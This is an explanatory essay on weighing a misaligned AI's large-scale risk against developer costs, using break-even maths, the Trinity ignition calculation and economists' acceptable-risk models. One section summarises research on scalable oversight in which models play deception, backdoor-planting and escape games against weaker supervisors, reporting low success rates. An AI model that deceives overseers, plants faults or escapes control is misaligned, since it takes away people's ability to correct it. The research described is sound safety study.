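# How the large-scale risks of a misaligned AI system are weighed against its developer's deadlines, costs and rivals

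## What is being compared, and how the comparison is made

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains large AI models and then sells them or uses them itself. Developers usually test a new model before releasing it, and the tests sometimes reveal a fault. The model may deceive its testers, help with requests it ought to refuse, or act outside the limits its developer set. *Repair* means correcting such a fault in an existing system, and can include withdrawing the system from use. *Alignment* is the wider job of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives the usual narrow definition, which is that a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

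Both jobs take time, and a developer that has not finished them must either wait or go ahead with what it has. The developer can list the consequences of waiting in advance. It keeps paying for salaries and computing power while the release date slips, revenue starts later, and a rival may catch up. Near-term limits like these (a deadline, a budget, staff, computing power, revenue, a rival's progress) are the *immediate constraints* on a project. Going ahead creates a chance, which nobody can estimate well, of harm to a very large number of people who have no part in the decision. To compare this risk with the consequences of waiting, the developer has to find a common unit for them.

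### When a harm is societal in scale

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classifies the risks that AI poses to whole societies. It distinguishes harm to individuals from harm to an entire society, such as large-scale damage to the financial system or the global supply chain, but also counts harm to individuals as societal if it is widespread enough. A *societal-scale risk* is therefore a chance of serious harm to a large population, up to the death of everyone.

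Critch and Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, sort these risks by who is accountable. Sometimes no single group is accountable, as in the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading programs from many firms interacted and took more than 1 trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. When one group built the system, the classification depends on what its members knew. Harm is "bigger than expected" if they foresaw no major impact, and "worse than expected" if they foresaw a large impact but thought it would be good. The type is "willful indifference" if they foresaw the harm and accepted it as a side effect of another goal, such as profit. The remaining two types cover deliberate harm, one by criminals and the other by states.

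A test result can therefore move a developer from one category to another. A company that releases a model with an unknown fault may cause harm that is worse than expected. Once its own tests have found the fault, releasing on schedule anyway looks much more like willful indifference. Critch and Russell illustrate this with an invented company whose software learns to win users by making them create problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. Employees complain, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy, and an outside audit finds nothing because the software is too opaque to analyse.

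The classification gives little guidance on the size of a harm. It has no explicit category for *omnicide*, the killing of everyone, as *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, although one of Critch and Russell's stories ends with the possible extinction of humanity. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, does give numerical thresholds. It defines a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of damage, or an intangible loss on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

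### The break-even test

The *expected loss* from a harm is its probability multiplied by its size. A 2 per cent chance of a fire that would cost 50 million dollars is an expected loss of 1 million. Delay lowers the expected loss if it lowers the probability, and it is worth having if

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times H > C + B$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of the harm if the developer goes ahead now, $p_1$ is the probability if it does the extra work first, and $H$ is the size of the harm in money. $C$ is what the delay costs the developer, and $B$ is what the public loses by receiving the system's benefits later. Dividing $C + B$ by $H$ gives the *break-even risk reduction*, the smallest fall in probability that would justify the delay. American negligence law uses a similar comparison.

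The break-even figure is useful because it can be calculated without knowing $p_0$. Someone still has to judge whether the extra work would reduce the risk by that much, after subtracting any risk the work adds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what its operators want will also do it for malicious operators. If extra work cuts the chance of an accident by 0.5 percentage points but raises the chance of misuse by 0.2 points, the reduction to compare with the break-even figure is 0.3 points.

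Deaths will usually make up most of $H$. Policy analysts convert them into dollars using the *value of a statistical life*, which is the price people put on a small reduction in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If each of 10,000 workers accepts an extra 1,000 dollars a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of dying, together they accept 10 million dollars for one expected death, which is about the figure used in US practice. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2023) gives the derivation that economists use. Let $\pi$ be the chance of dying, $w$ a person's income and $u$ the wellbeing that the income brings. As $\pi$ rises slightly from near zero, income must rise at the rate $u/u'$ to keep expected wellbeing, $(1-\pi)\,u(w)$, constant, where $u'$ is the wellbeing from one more dollar. That rate is the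 value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks to themselves, and it becomes less reliable as the risk to each person grows, since hardly anyone would accept certain death for 10 million dollars.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a three-month delay would cost a developer $5 billion, and the harm it fears is 1 million deaths. Valued at $10 million each, those deaths come to $10 trillion. Leaving aside for now the benefits to the public that the delay would postpone, society breaks even if the delay lowers the probability of the harm by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000, which is $5 billion divided by $10 trillion.

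The developer's own break-even point is higher. If the company is worth 1 trillion dollars, it cannot lose more than that, however many people die, so a delay that costs it 5 billion dollars breaks even only if it cuts the probability of the harm by 0.5 percentage points. The other 9 trillion dollars of harm is an *external cost*, which falls on people other than the one who decides. If the extra work would cut the probability by 0.2 points, the delay is worth 20 billion dollars to everyone together but only 2 billion to the company, so a company that considers only its owners' money will not wait. The 0.5 figure also assumes that the company would certainly lose everything. If there is only an even chance that anyone would trace the harm to its model, its break-even point rises to 1 percentage point.

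Now add the benefits that the public receives late. If the model would be worth 80 billion dollars a year to its users beyond what they pay for it, three months' delay costs them 20 billion. Society's break-even point rises to 25 billion divided by 10 trillion, or 0.25 points, and the delay that looked clearly worthwhile at 0.2 points now fails. The answer moves quickly with this one figure:

| Public benefit lost through the delay | Society's break-even fall | Company's break-even fall |
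|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 billion dollars | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
| 45 billion dollars | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 95 billion dollars | 1 point | 0.5 points |

Below 45 billion dollars the company is less cautious than the public would want, and above it the company is more cautious, since it bears all of its own delay costs and collects only some of the model's benefits. An external cost therefore does not by itself justify waiting. The result depends just as heavily on $H$. With 100 million deaths instead of 1 million, society's break-even point in the last row drops from 1 point to 0.01, and no plausible figure for three months of postponed benefits would raise it to the company's.

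Rivals affect both the cost to society and the reduction in risk. If 3 billion of the developer's 5 billion dollar loss is sales that go to a competitor, the competitor gains that 3 billion and society loses only 2 billion. Customers who switch still get most of the benefit. But if the competitor's model has the same fault, much of the reduction in risk disappears too.

### Risk that comes with time, and risk that comes with each advance

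How much a delay lowers the probability of disaster depends on what causes the risk. Some risk builds up over time, because a faulty system in daily use might cause a disaster in any month. The *hazard rate* is the chance per month or year that this happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate $h$, the probability over a period $T$ is $1 - e^{-hT}$. At 0.1 per cent a month, the probability over a year is about 1.2 per cent, and taking the system out of service for three of the twelve months lowers it by about 0.3 percentage points.

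Other risk accrues with each advance in capability. The dangerous moment may be the first time anyone runs a more capable model. If each new generation carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, ten generations carry about a 9.6 per cent chance, whether they arrive over five years or fifteen. A developer that delays such a model for three months and does nothing else postpones the risk without reducing it, at a cost of 5 billion dollars. The delay is valuable only for what the developer does or learns in that time. Suppose the 1 per cent is the chance that the model has a disastrous hidden fault, and three months of testing would find such a fault three times in ten. If the developer acts on what it finds, the probability of disaster falls by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth 30 billion dollars in the worked example.

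Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds both forms in the work of the economist Charles Jones, who has estimated how much AI risk a society should accept and how much it should spend to reduce that risk. In one of Jones's models the probability of catastrophe builds up with the use of AI, following the formula above, while in the other it is a single probability that spending on safety reduces. Lashkari doubts that the two choices can be separated so easily in practice, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops.

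A decision can involve both the risk that comes with an advance and the risk that comes with time, and a delay can affect them in opposite ways. Holding back a new, better-aligned model lowers the risk that comes with the advance, but it also keeps the older, worse-aligned model in service and prolongs exposure to its hazard.

### Why spread-out harms tend to lose

In the worked example, a fall of 0.05 points is worth 5 billion dollars to the 8 billion people at risk, or about 63 cents each. The developer also has 5 billion dollars at stake but does not share it with anyone.

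The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a benefit goes to every member of a group whether or not they helped to obtain it, each member does best by leaving the work to others. In a large group, each person's share is tiny and so is the difference their effort makes, so the group may do nothing even though its members would gain enormously in total. Small groups often organise when each member has a lot at stake. The main exceptions Olson allowed were groups that can compel members to contribute or offer them something private in return, as trade unions do. People exposed to a possible AI disaster can do neither unless a government acts for them.

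The experts in the MIT survey described the same mismatch, judging AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governance bodies the most responsible for dealing with them. MIT's researchers note that this mismatch is common in other industries. Passengers, for example, are more exposed to aviation failures than manufacturers are. Aviation, medicines and nuclear power address the mismatch with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, but the researchers describe comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent".

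Olson's reasoning applies among the developers as well. When one company slows down, everyone shares the added safety, but only that company loses ground. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, add a *winner's curse*, in which the developer most likely to release a dangerous system is, other things being equal, the one that most underestimates the danger. Even if developers' estimates were right on average, the developer behind the riskiest release would tend to have estimated the danger too low.

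Sympathy corrects for little of this, because people's concern grows far more slowly than the number of victims, an effect psychologists call *scope insensitivity*. In 1991 researchers asked people in two Georgia shopping malls how much their household would pay each year, through higher prices, to keep migrating birds from dying in oil-waste ponds. Some read that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000, and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. In a companion survey, shoppers offered less on average to reduce the effects of all oil spills ($95) than to reduce those of small spills alone ($144).

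Researchers still dispute how general the finding is. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson counted more than 30 tests with separate samples, replying to critics who said that few existed outside the work of Exxon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and the result was ambiguous.

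The evidence on human lives is suggestive but rather thin. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a minister who could spend up to 100,000 pounds on each of several flood-protection projects. They gave an average of 13,175 pounds to save one British life, and 7.04 pounds per person in a group of more than 10,000. The cap makes the second figure less striking, since it allowed at most 9.25 pounds each for 10,812 people. The small groups are better evidence because hardly anyone reached the cap there. Participants gave an average of 721 pounds a head for 32 people, so total spending rose only from about 13,000 pounds for one person to about 23,000 pounds for 32.

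Other experiments suggest that people attend to proportions. In one described in *Compassionate Conservation Clashes With Conservation Biology*, aid would save 4,500 refugees in Rwandan camps regardless of how many were in danger, yet support for sending it fell as the camps' endangered population grew. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) found signs that compassion begins to decline when a second life is in danger, though *The elusive power of the individual victim* did not find that appeals about one victim work better than appeals about many.

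Human extinction is the extreme case. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans how likely human extinction is this century, and the median answer was 5 per cent. The median respondent said the likelihood would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected-value reasoning did not change people's priorities. Their priorities need not be mistaken, since people may doubt that spending on prevention would achieve anything, although most respondents thought society could reduce the risk. The results suggest that public pressure on a developer will not closely track expected loss.

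A delay is also hard to defend afterwards. If it works, the accounts show that it cost 5 billion dollars, but nobody sees the disaster it prevented. A manager who goes ahead despite a 0.5 per cent risk of disaster will look right 199 times in 200.

### Rules other than expected value

Regulators of dangerous industries seldom rely on expected value alone. One alternative is a fixed limit on risk that ordinarily applies however large the benefits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public who bears it for the sake of others. For a single accident that kills 50 or more people, the limit is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year.

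AI would far exceed such a limit if the experts in the MIT survey are right. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. Ten per cent over five years is about 2 per cent a year, some hundred times the British limit for an accident with 50 deaths. MIT's researchers say that this would be intolerable under most established frameworks. The comparison is loose, because the survey counts 100 billion dollars of damage as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, and because the probabilities are opinions, whereas an engineer would have failure records.

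A limit protects people whose sacrifice an expected-value sum might justify by a large enough benefit to others. But applying it requires knowing the level of the risk, $p_0$, which the break-even test does not require. It also gives a developer no reason to reduce the risk further once the risk is below the limit.

British practice fills that second gap by requiring companies to reduce risk *as low as reasonably practicable*. The phrase goes back to the Court of Appeal's decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), under which an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test still compares cost with risk, but it favours safety. If "grossly" means ten times, society's break-even point in the worked example, with no public benefits lost, falls from 0.05 points to 0.005. Nobody has fixed the multiple for AI, and the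 choice would decide many cases.

Giving extra weight to irreversible harm has a firmer basis in theory. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an action cannot be undone and better information is coming, waiting has value even for someone who is indifferent to risk. If the developer can withdraw a model and repair the damage, releasing it and learning from what goes wrong may be better than waiting. After an irreversible disaster, that information comes too late to use, so the developer has to learn before release. The argument supports delay only if the developer learns something from it. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, as when a company never regains its lead, or when patients die waiting for a treatment that the system would have helped to find.

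Lashkari also considers *ambiguity aversion*, for cases where the probabilities themselves are in doubt. The decider judges each action by its worst plausible probability. Suppose the chance of disaster is between 0.01 and 2 per cent if the developer releases now, and between 0.01 and 1 per cent if it waits. Under this rule, the developer compares 2 with 1 and values the delay at one percentage point of risk, or 100 billion dollars in the worked example, so the result depends on who sets the top of each range.

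### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

An old objection to expected value is that a large enough harm can outweigh everything else, even if its probability is tiny and poorly founded. If a good future would hold 10 quadrillion people and each life is valued at 10 million dollars, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 100 billion dollars. A developer would have to accept a ruinous delay based on a guess that no evidence could check. Philosophers call the general problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill an astronomical number of people by magic. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to give paying the higher expected value.

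Shulman and Thornley accept the objection only against the *longtermist* argument, which counts all the people who might live in the future. They say that it "overshoots", since it would have governments impose extreme costs on the living for minuscule reductions in risk. They instead count only the present generation and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which on their estimates still supports much more spending against catastrophes than governments now undertake. With 8 billion lives at stake, the same one-in-a-trillion cut in risk is worth 80,000 dollars to the whole world. This sum cannot grow without limit, because it depends on what people will pay to protect themselves. The drawback is that the calculation gives future people no weight, which many readers will find hard to accept, particularly for extinction.

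Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This answers Pascal's mugger, but it also lets a developer split a large risk into parts that each fall below the threshold. A hundred releases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, carry a combined risk of about 1 per cent. Any threshold would have to apply to the combined risk from the whole series of decisions and from all developers.

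The most direct reply is that the probabilities under discussion are not tiny. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI causes extinction, or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 per cent. They also admit that such researchers' answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many questions in a later survey took the "AI-doomer" perspective. To reach society's break-even point, a delay must reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points. That is a hundredth of a 5 per cent risk, a tenth of a 0.5 per cent risk, and all of a 0.05 per cent risk. The case for waiting can therefore hold if the surveys overstate the risk tenfold, but probably not if they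 overstate it a hundredfold.

Those surveys cover AI as a whole, but a developer has to decide whether to delay one model by a few months. The test requires an estimate of how much three months of testing would lower the risk from a particular system, and no survey has asked experts for one. The same demand for evidence applies to those who want to go ahead. Claims that the next model will cure diseases or decide a race between nations also rest on a guessed probability multiplied by a very large benefit, and a developer that dismisses speculative harms has no good reason to count speculative benefits in full.

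## The 1940s calculation of whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists in the United States had to judge whether the atomic bomb they were designing might kill everyone. They were working for the Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret wartime programme, and feared that Germany was building a bomb too. This is the earliest well-documented case of people working under time pressure weighing a small chance of destroying humanity. Unlike AI developers today, the physicists had a theory they could use to calculate the danger.

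Edward Teller raised the question when he asked a group of about eight colleagues in Berkeley, California, whether an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the train to consult Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory. Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) describes how the two men discussed the question at Compton's lake house in Michigan and concluded that they needed more experiments to rule out the danger. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they also decided that the German threat left them no option but to continue while they tried to quantify the risk.

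Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found ignition of the atmosphere "incredibly unlikely". He described the episode in 1991 to the science writer John Horgan, who published the transcript as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe said Teller and Oppenheimer quickly accepted his result.

### What it would take to burn the air

Two nitrogen nuclei repel each other because both carry positive charge. If they collide fast enough to overcome the repulsion, they can fuse and form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times the energy of a chemical reaction between two molecules. The new nuclei fly off and heat the nuclei around them, which may then fuse too.

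For the reaction to spread, each heated region of air has to gain more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss is through electrons, which take some of the heat from the nuclei and give off X-rays as they swerve past them. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so their energy escapes without heating the next layer. Both the gain and the loss rise with temperature, and the danger depends on whether the gain ever exceeds the loss.

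Teller worked this out in detail with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known by its number, LA-602. They defined a safety factor:

$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain}}$$

The reaction dies out if the safety factor is above 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, that every reaction would release the full 17.7 MeV, and that all this energy would stay where it was produced. Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell to about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke point out that a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees.

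To reach the dangerous temperature, a bomb would also have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air at once. X-rays leaving so large a volume would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy, an effect called Compton scattering, which increases the safety margin. Steam from the oceans would add hydrogen to the air, but the reactions of hydrogen with nitrogen could not add more energy than the calculation already allowed for.

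The three physicists still saw a distant possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way. They wrote that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations."

In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built an accelerator to measure the reaction, though no one told them directly why the data were needed. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that a bomb could ignite the oceans only if they held about twenty times more deuterium (heavy hydrogen) than they do and the bomb had a yield of 20 million megatons, some 400,000 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded.

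### Who decided

The first test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Germany, the rival whose progress had justified pressing ahead in 1942, had surrendered ten weeks earlier. The war with Japan continued, and President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, which gave the project a new deadline. The experiments that Oppenheimer and Compton had thought necessary were still years away.

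The theorists already considered the question settled. Bethe told Horgan that ignition never occurred to him as he watched the test, and that he worried only that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped to design, would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets beforehand on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the air had caught fire because the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

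The strength of the pre-test calculation is harder to judge, because LA-602 came thirteen months after Trinity and an earlier report, from 1943, remained unpublished. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing at the time that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk look larger.

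A very small group made the decision, and the people who checked the danger were colleagues who were building the bomb. There is little sign that the group asked the civilian government, and secrecy prevented them from asking anyone else, including the people living near the test site. Bethe published a reassurance for the public in March 1946, eight months after the test. That month the physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate from outside the project, wrote to Bethe to object to plans for an underwater explosion. He said that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak.

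### Compton's three in a million

The three-in-a-million figure that people now associate with Trinity comes from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, which she published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after the test. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Compton told her that he would not have proceeded if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck wrote that the calculated chance was "slightly less" and that the work went on.

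Taken at face value, this is a fixed limit of the kind that safety regulators use. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, fewer than the war in Asia was killing each month. But Compton also told Buck that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", a quotation that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also reprints. That standard is stricter than the limit because it allows no chance at all.

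Bethe rejected the story, replying in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of ignition. He told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying because he never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. The physics as Bethe and Teller presented it doesn't yield a figure like three in a million, because a safety factor is a ratio of energies, not a probability. Compton may have had a private limit in mind, but Buck's article is weak evidence that anyone used it to decide.

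The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan's addendum gives it as one in three million, and a 2025 paper on AI as three in 100,000, about ninety times as high.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Bethe's certainty rested on the argument being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what a calculated probability is worth when the argument behind it might be flawed. The experts' calculation supplies only $q$, the probability of catastrophe if they have made no mistake. Let $f$ be the chance that their argument is flawed, and $r$ the probability of catastrophe if it is. The probability that matters is

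$$(1-f)\,q + f\,r$$

Suppose the experts calculate a one in a billion risk of catastrophe, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the experts' figure and practically all of the total.

One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often experts go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals which implies that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the top ones. They also cite a sample of papers in two leading journals in which about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors. If the Trinity calculation had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, then even an argument that ruled out ignition would have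 met Compton's limit only if the chance of ignition, given a flaw, was below 0.3 per cent.

Their main example is a particle accelerator. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, physicists calculated that the risk of its producing a form of matter that would consume the earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the earth and other bodies have survived natural particle collisions, but if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on a planet that had been lucky would be alive to do the calculation. Nobody corrected this until the collider had run for five years, and the corrected risk was even smaller.

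The same reasoning undermines even smaller figures, because nobody can be sure enough of an argument to justify them. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster.

If experts calculate a risk of 30 per cent, doubt about the calculation could mean that the true risk is lower or higher, but a calculated risk of one in a billion has almost no room to be lower. Ord and colleagues say this argument does not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them harmless. Without any plausible mechanism, they argue, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They accept that their own paper may be wrong, but calculate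 that even a 10 per cent chance that it is right would raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

Their argument does not show that Trinity was reckless, since nobody knows what value to give $r$, the chance of ignition given a flaw, and later measurements supported Bethe's conclusion. It does suggest that delay can be useful, because it gives time for a second, independent argument, and two such arguments are less likely to both be wrong than one is alone. They also recommend having one team assess the danger and a separate team, which the wartime physicists lacked, look for flaws in the assessment.

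### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model treated lithium-7, which made up much of the lithium in the fuel, as inert. Under intense neutron bombardment it broke up, produced more fuel, and supplied most of the energy. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model rather than of the theory or the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to an arithmetic error, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric.

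Fallout reached the inhabited Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account from the time, puts the number of people with radioactive poisoning at several hundred. The people whose mistake harmed them had never consulted them.

Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists could leave out an important reaction when they knew the stakes were high. It is weaker evidence against LA-602, because the Bravo designers were making a best estimate of the yield, which could be too high or too low, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately chose pessimistic values for each uncertain quantity. But pessimistic values don't protect against leaving a process out of the model. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the 1946 analysis did omit one, the reaction of the bomb's neutrons with nitrogen to form radioactive carbon. That reaction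 could not ignite the air, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the share of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere.

### The Compton constant

AI researchers use the story as a model for what a developer should know before going ahead. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) define the *Compton constant* as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI system. They call the original story apocryphal, but say better estimates of the constant would matter for policy, as Compton's figure supposedly did.

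"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" studies a plan in which people use a weaker AI system that they trust to supervise a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. If any step fails, the whole plan fails. To estimate how often that happens, the researchers had language models of different abilities play four games against each other, in which one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it. They fitted lines to the results, relating skill at each game to general ability. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed with the best number of steps when the final system was 400 points stronger than the first supervisor on a chess-style rating scale. On that scale, a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

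| Game | What the supervising side must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the one secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a fault planted in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random would score 50 per cent in the debate game, so even the best result is close to chance. If the figures were read directly as Compton constants, they would put the probability of losing control between 48 and 91 per cent, more than 100,000 times Compton's limit.

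Engels and colleagues do not read them that way. The models role-played deception because they were prompted to, and planning an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. The rating of general ability comes from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, an imperfect measure. The games tested one link at a time, so the figures for a whole chain assume that failures are independent. Real supervisors could combine several methods, but a real system might be better at deception than a model playing a part. The figures are most useful for comparing methods. In Backdoor Code, for instance, extra ability helps the attacker more than the defender, which is a reason not to rely on code review by a weaker model.

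A single probability also doesn't show how often the danger recurs. If each attempt at supervision fails with probability $p$ and developers make one attempt every $\tau$ years, the chance of still being in control after $t$ years is $(1-p)^{t/\tau}$. With $p$ at 10 per cent and one attempt a year, that chance falls to a half in about six and a half years. Applying any cap on the hazard rate, such as a proposed limit of 1 per cent a month, would require estimates of both $p$ and $\tau$.

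### What AI lacks

Bethe and his colleagues went ahead with the Trinity test believing there was no risk of igniting the atmosphere. Their confidence came from a theory of how nuclei collide and how hot matter radiates, which other scientists had tested on other problems, including how stars burn. The history therefore only partly supports the claim, made by some people who work on AI, that Trinity proves rivalry makes scientists gamble with the planet.

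AI has nothing comparable. Its best-known regularities are the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as empirical regularities, "not mathematical guarantees", which may break down beyond the observed range. Even a perfect scaling law would not predict whether a model will deceive the people who supervise it. AI developers therefore have no safety argument of the kind that Ord and colleagues examine, and can only make a judgement about the whole risk.

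A developer that has no theory for calculating a risk still has to estimate it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the fatal launch of 1986. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that people who cannot avoid a choice have to use them anyway. The probabilities claimed for AI are not tiny, so the problem of trusting a one-in-a-billion figure hardly arises.

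LA-602 was persuasive because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could assume the worst about everything they had not measured and still find that the air would not burn. A developer can argue similarly about a weak model, by assuming that it would try to cause a disaster and showing that it lacks the ability. Once a model is capable enough to cause one, the same assumption no longer leads to a reassuring answer, and the developer has to rely on a best estimate of how the model will behave, as the designers of Castle Bravo relied on a best estimate of the bomb's yield.

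## Economists' estimates of how much AI risk to accept and how much to spend on reducing it

Compton's supposed limit of three in a million was not based on a calculation of gains. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how large a chance of extinction from AI a society should accept in return for much faster growth. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, uses some numbers that he admits he made up. His aim is to show how the answer changes with the assumptions.

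### How large a risk to accept

Suppose AI would raise the growth of consumption per person from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent, but switching it on carries a single chance, $\delta$, of killing everyone at once. Jones gives the decision to a *social planner*, an imaginary ruler who adds up everyone's wellbeing, now and in the future:

$$U(g,m)=\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,N_t\,u(c_t)\,dt$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of people alive at time $t$, $c_t$ is what each of them consumes, and $u$ is the wellbeing this brings, with death counted as zero. Consumption grows at rate $g$, people die at rate $m$, and $\rho$ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The planner should switch the AI on if $(1-\delta)$ times the total with AI is larger than the total without it. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

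$$\delta^{*}=1-\frac{U(g_0,m_0)}{U(g_{AI},m_{AI})}$$

The result depends mostly on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones sets the average American's consumption today at 1. He sets the value of a year of life at 6, because American policymakers' figures imply that it is worth about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times the 40,000 or so that the average person consumes. If $\gamma$ is 1, wellbeing is $6+\log c$ (*log utility*), where $c$ is consumption, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount without limit. If $\gamma$ is 2, wellbeing is $7-1/c$, which never exceeds 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now.

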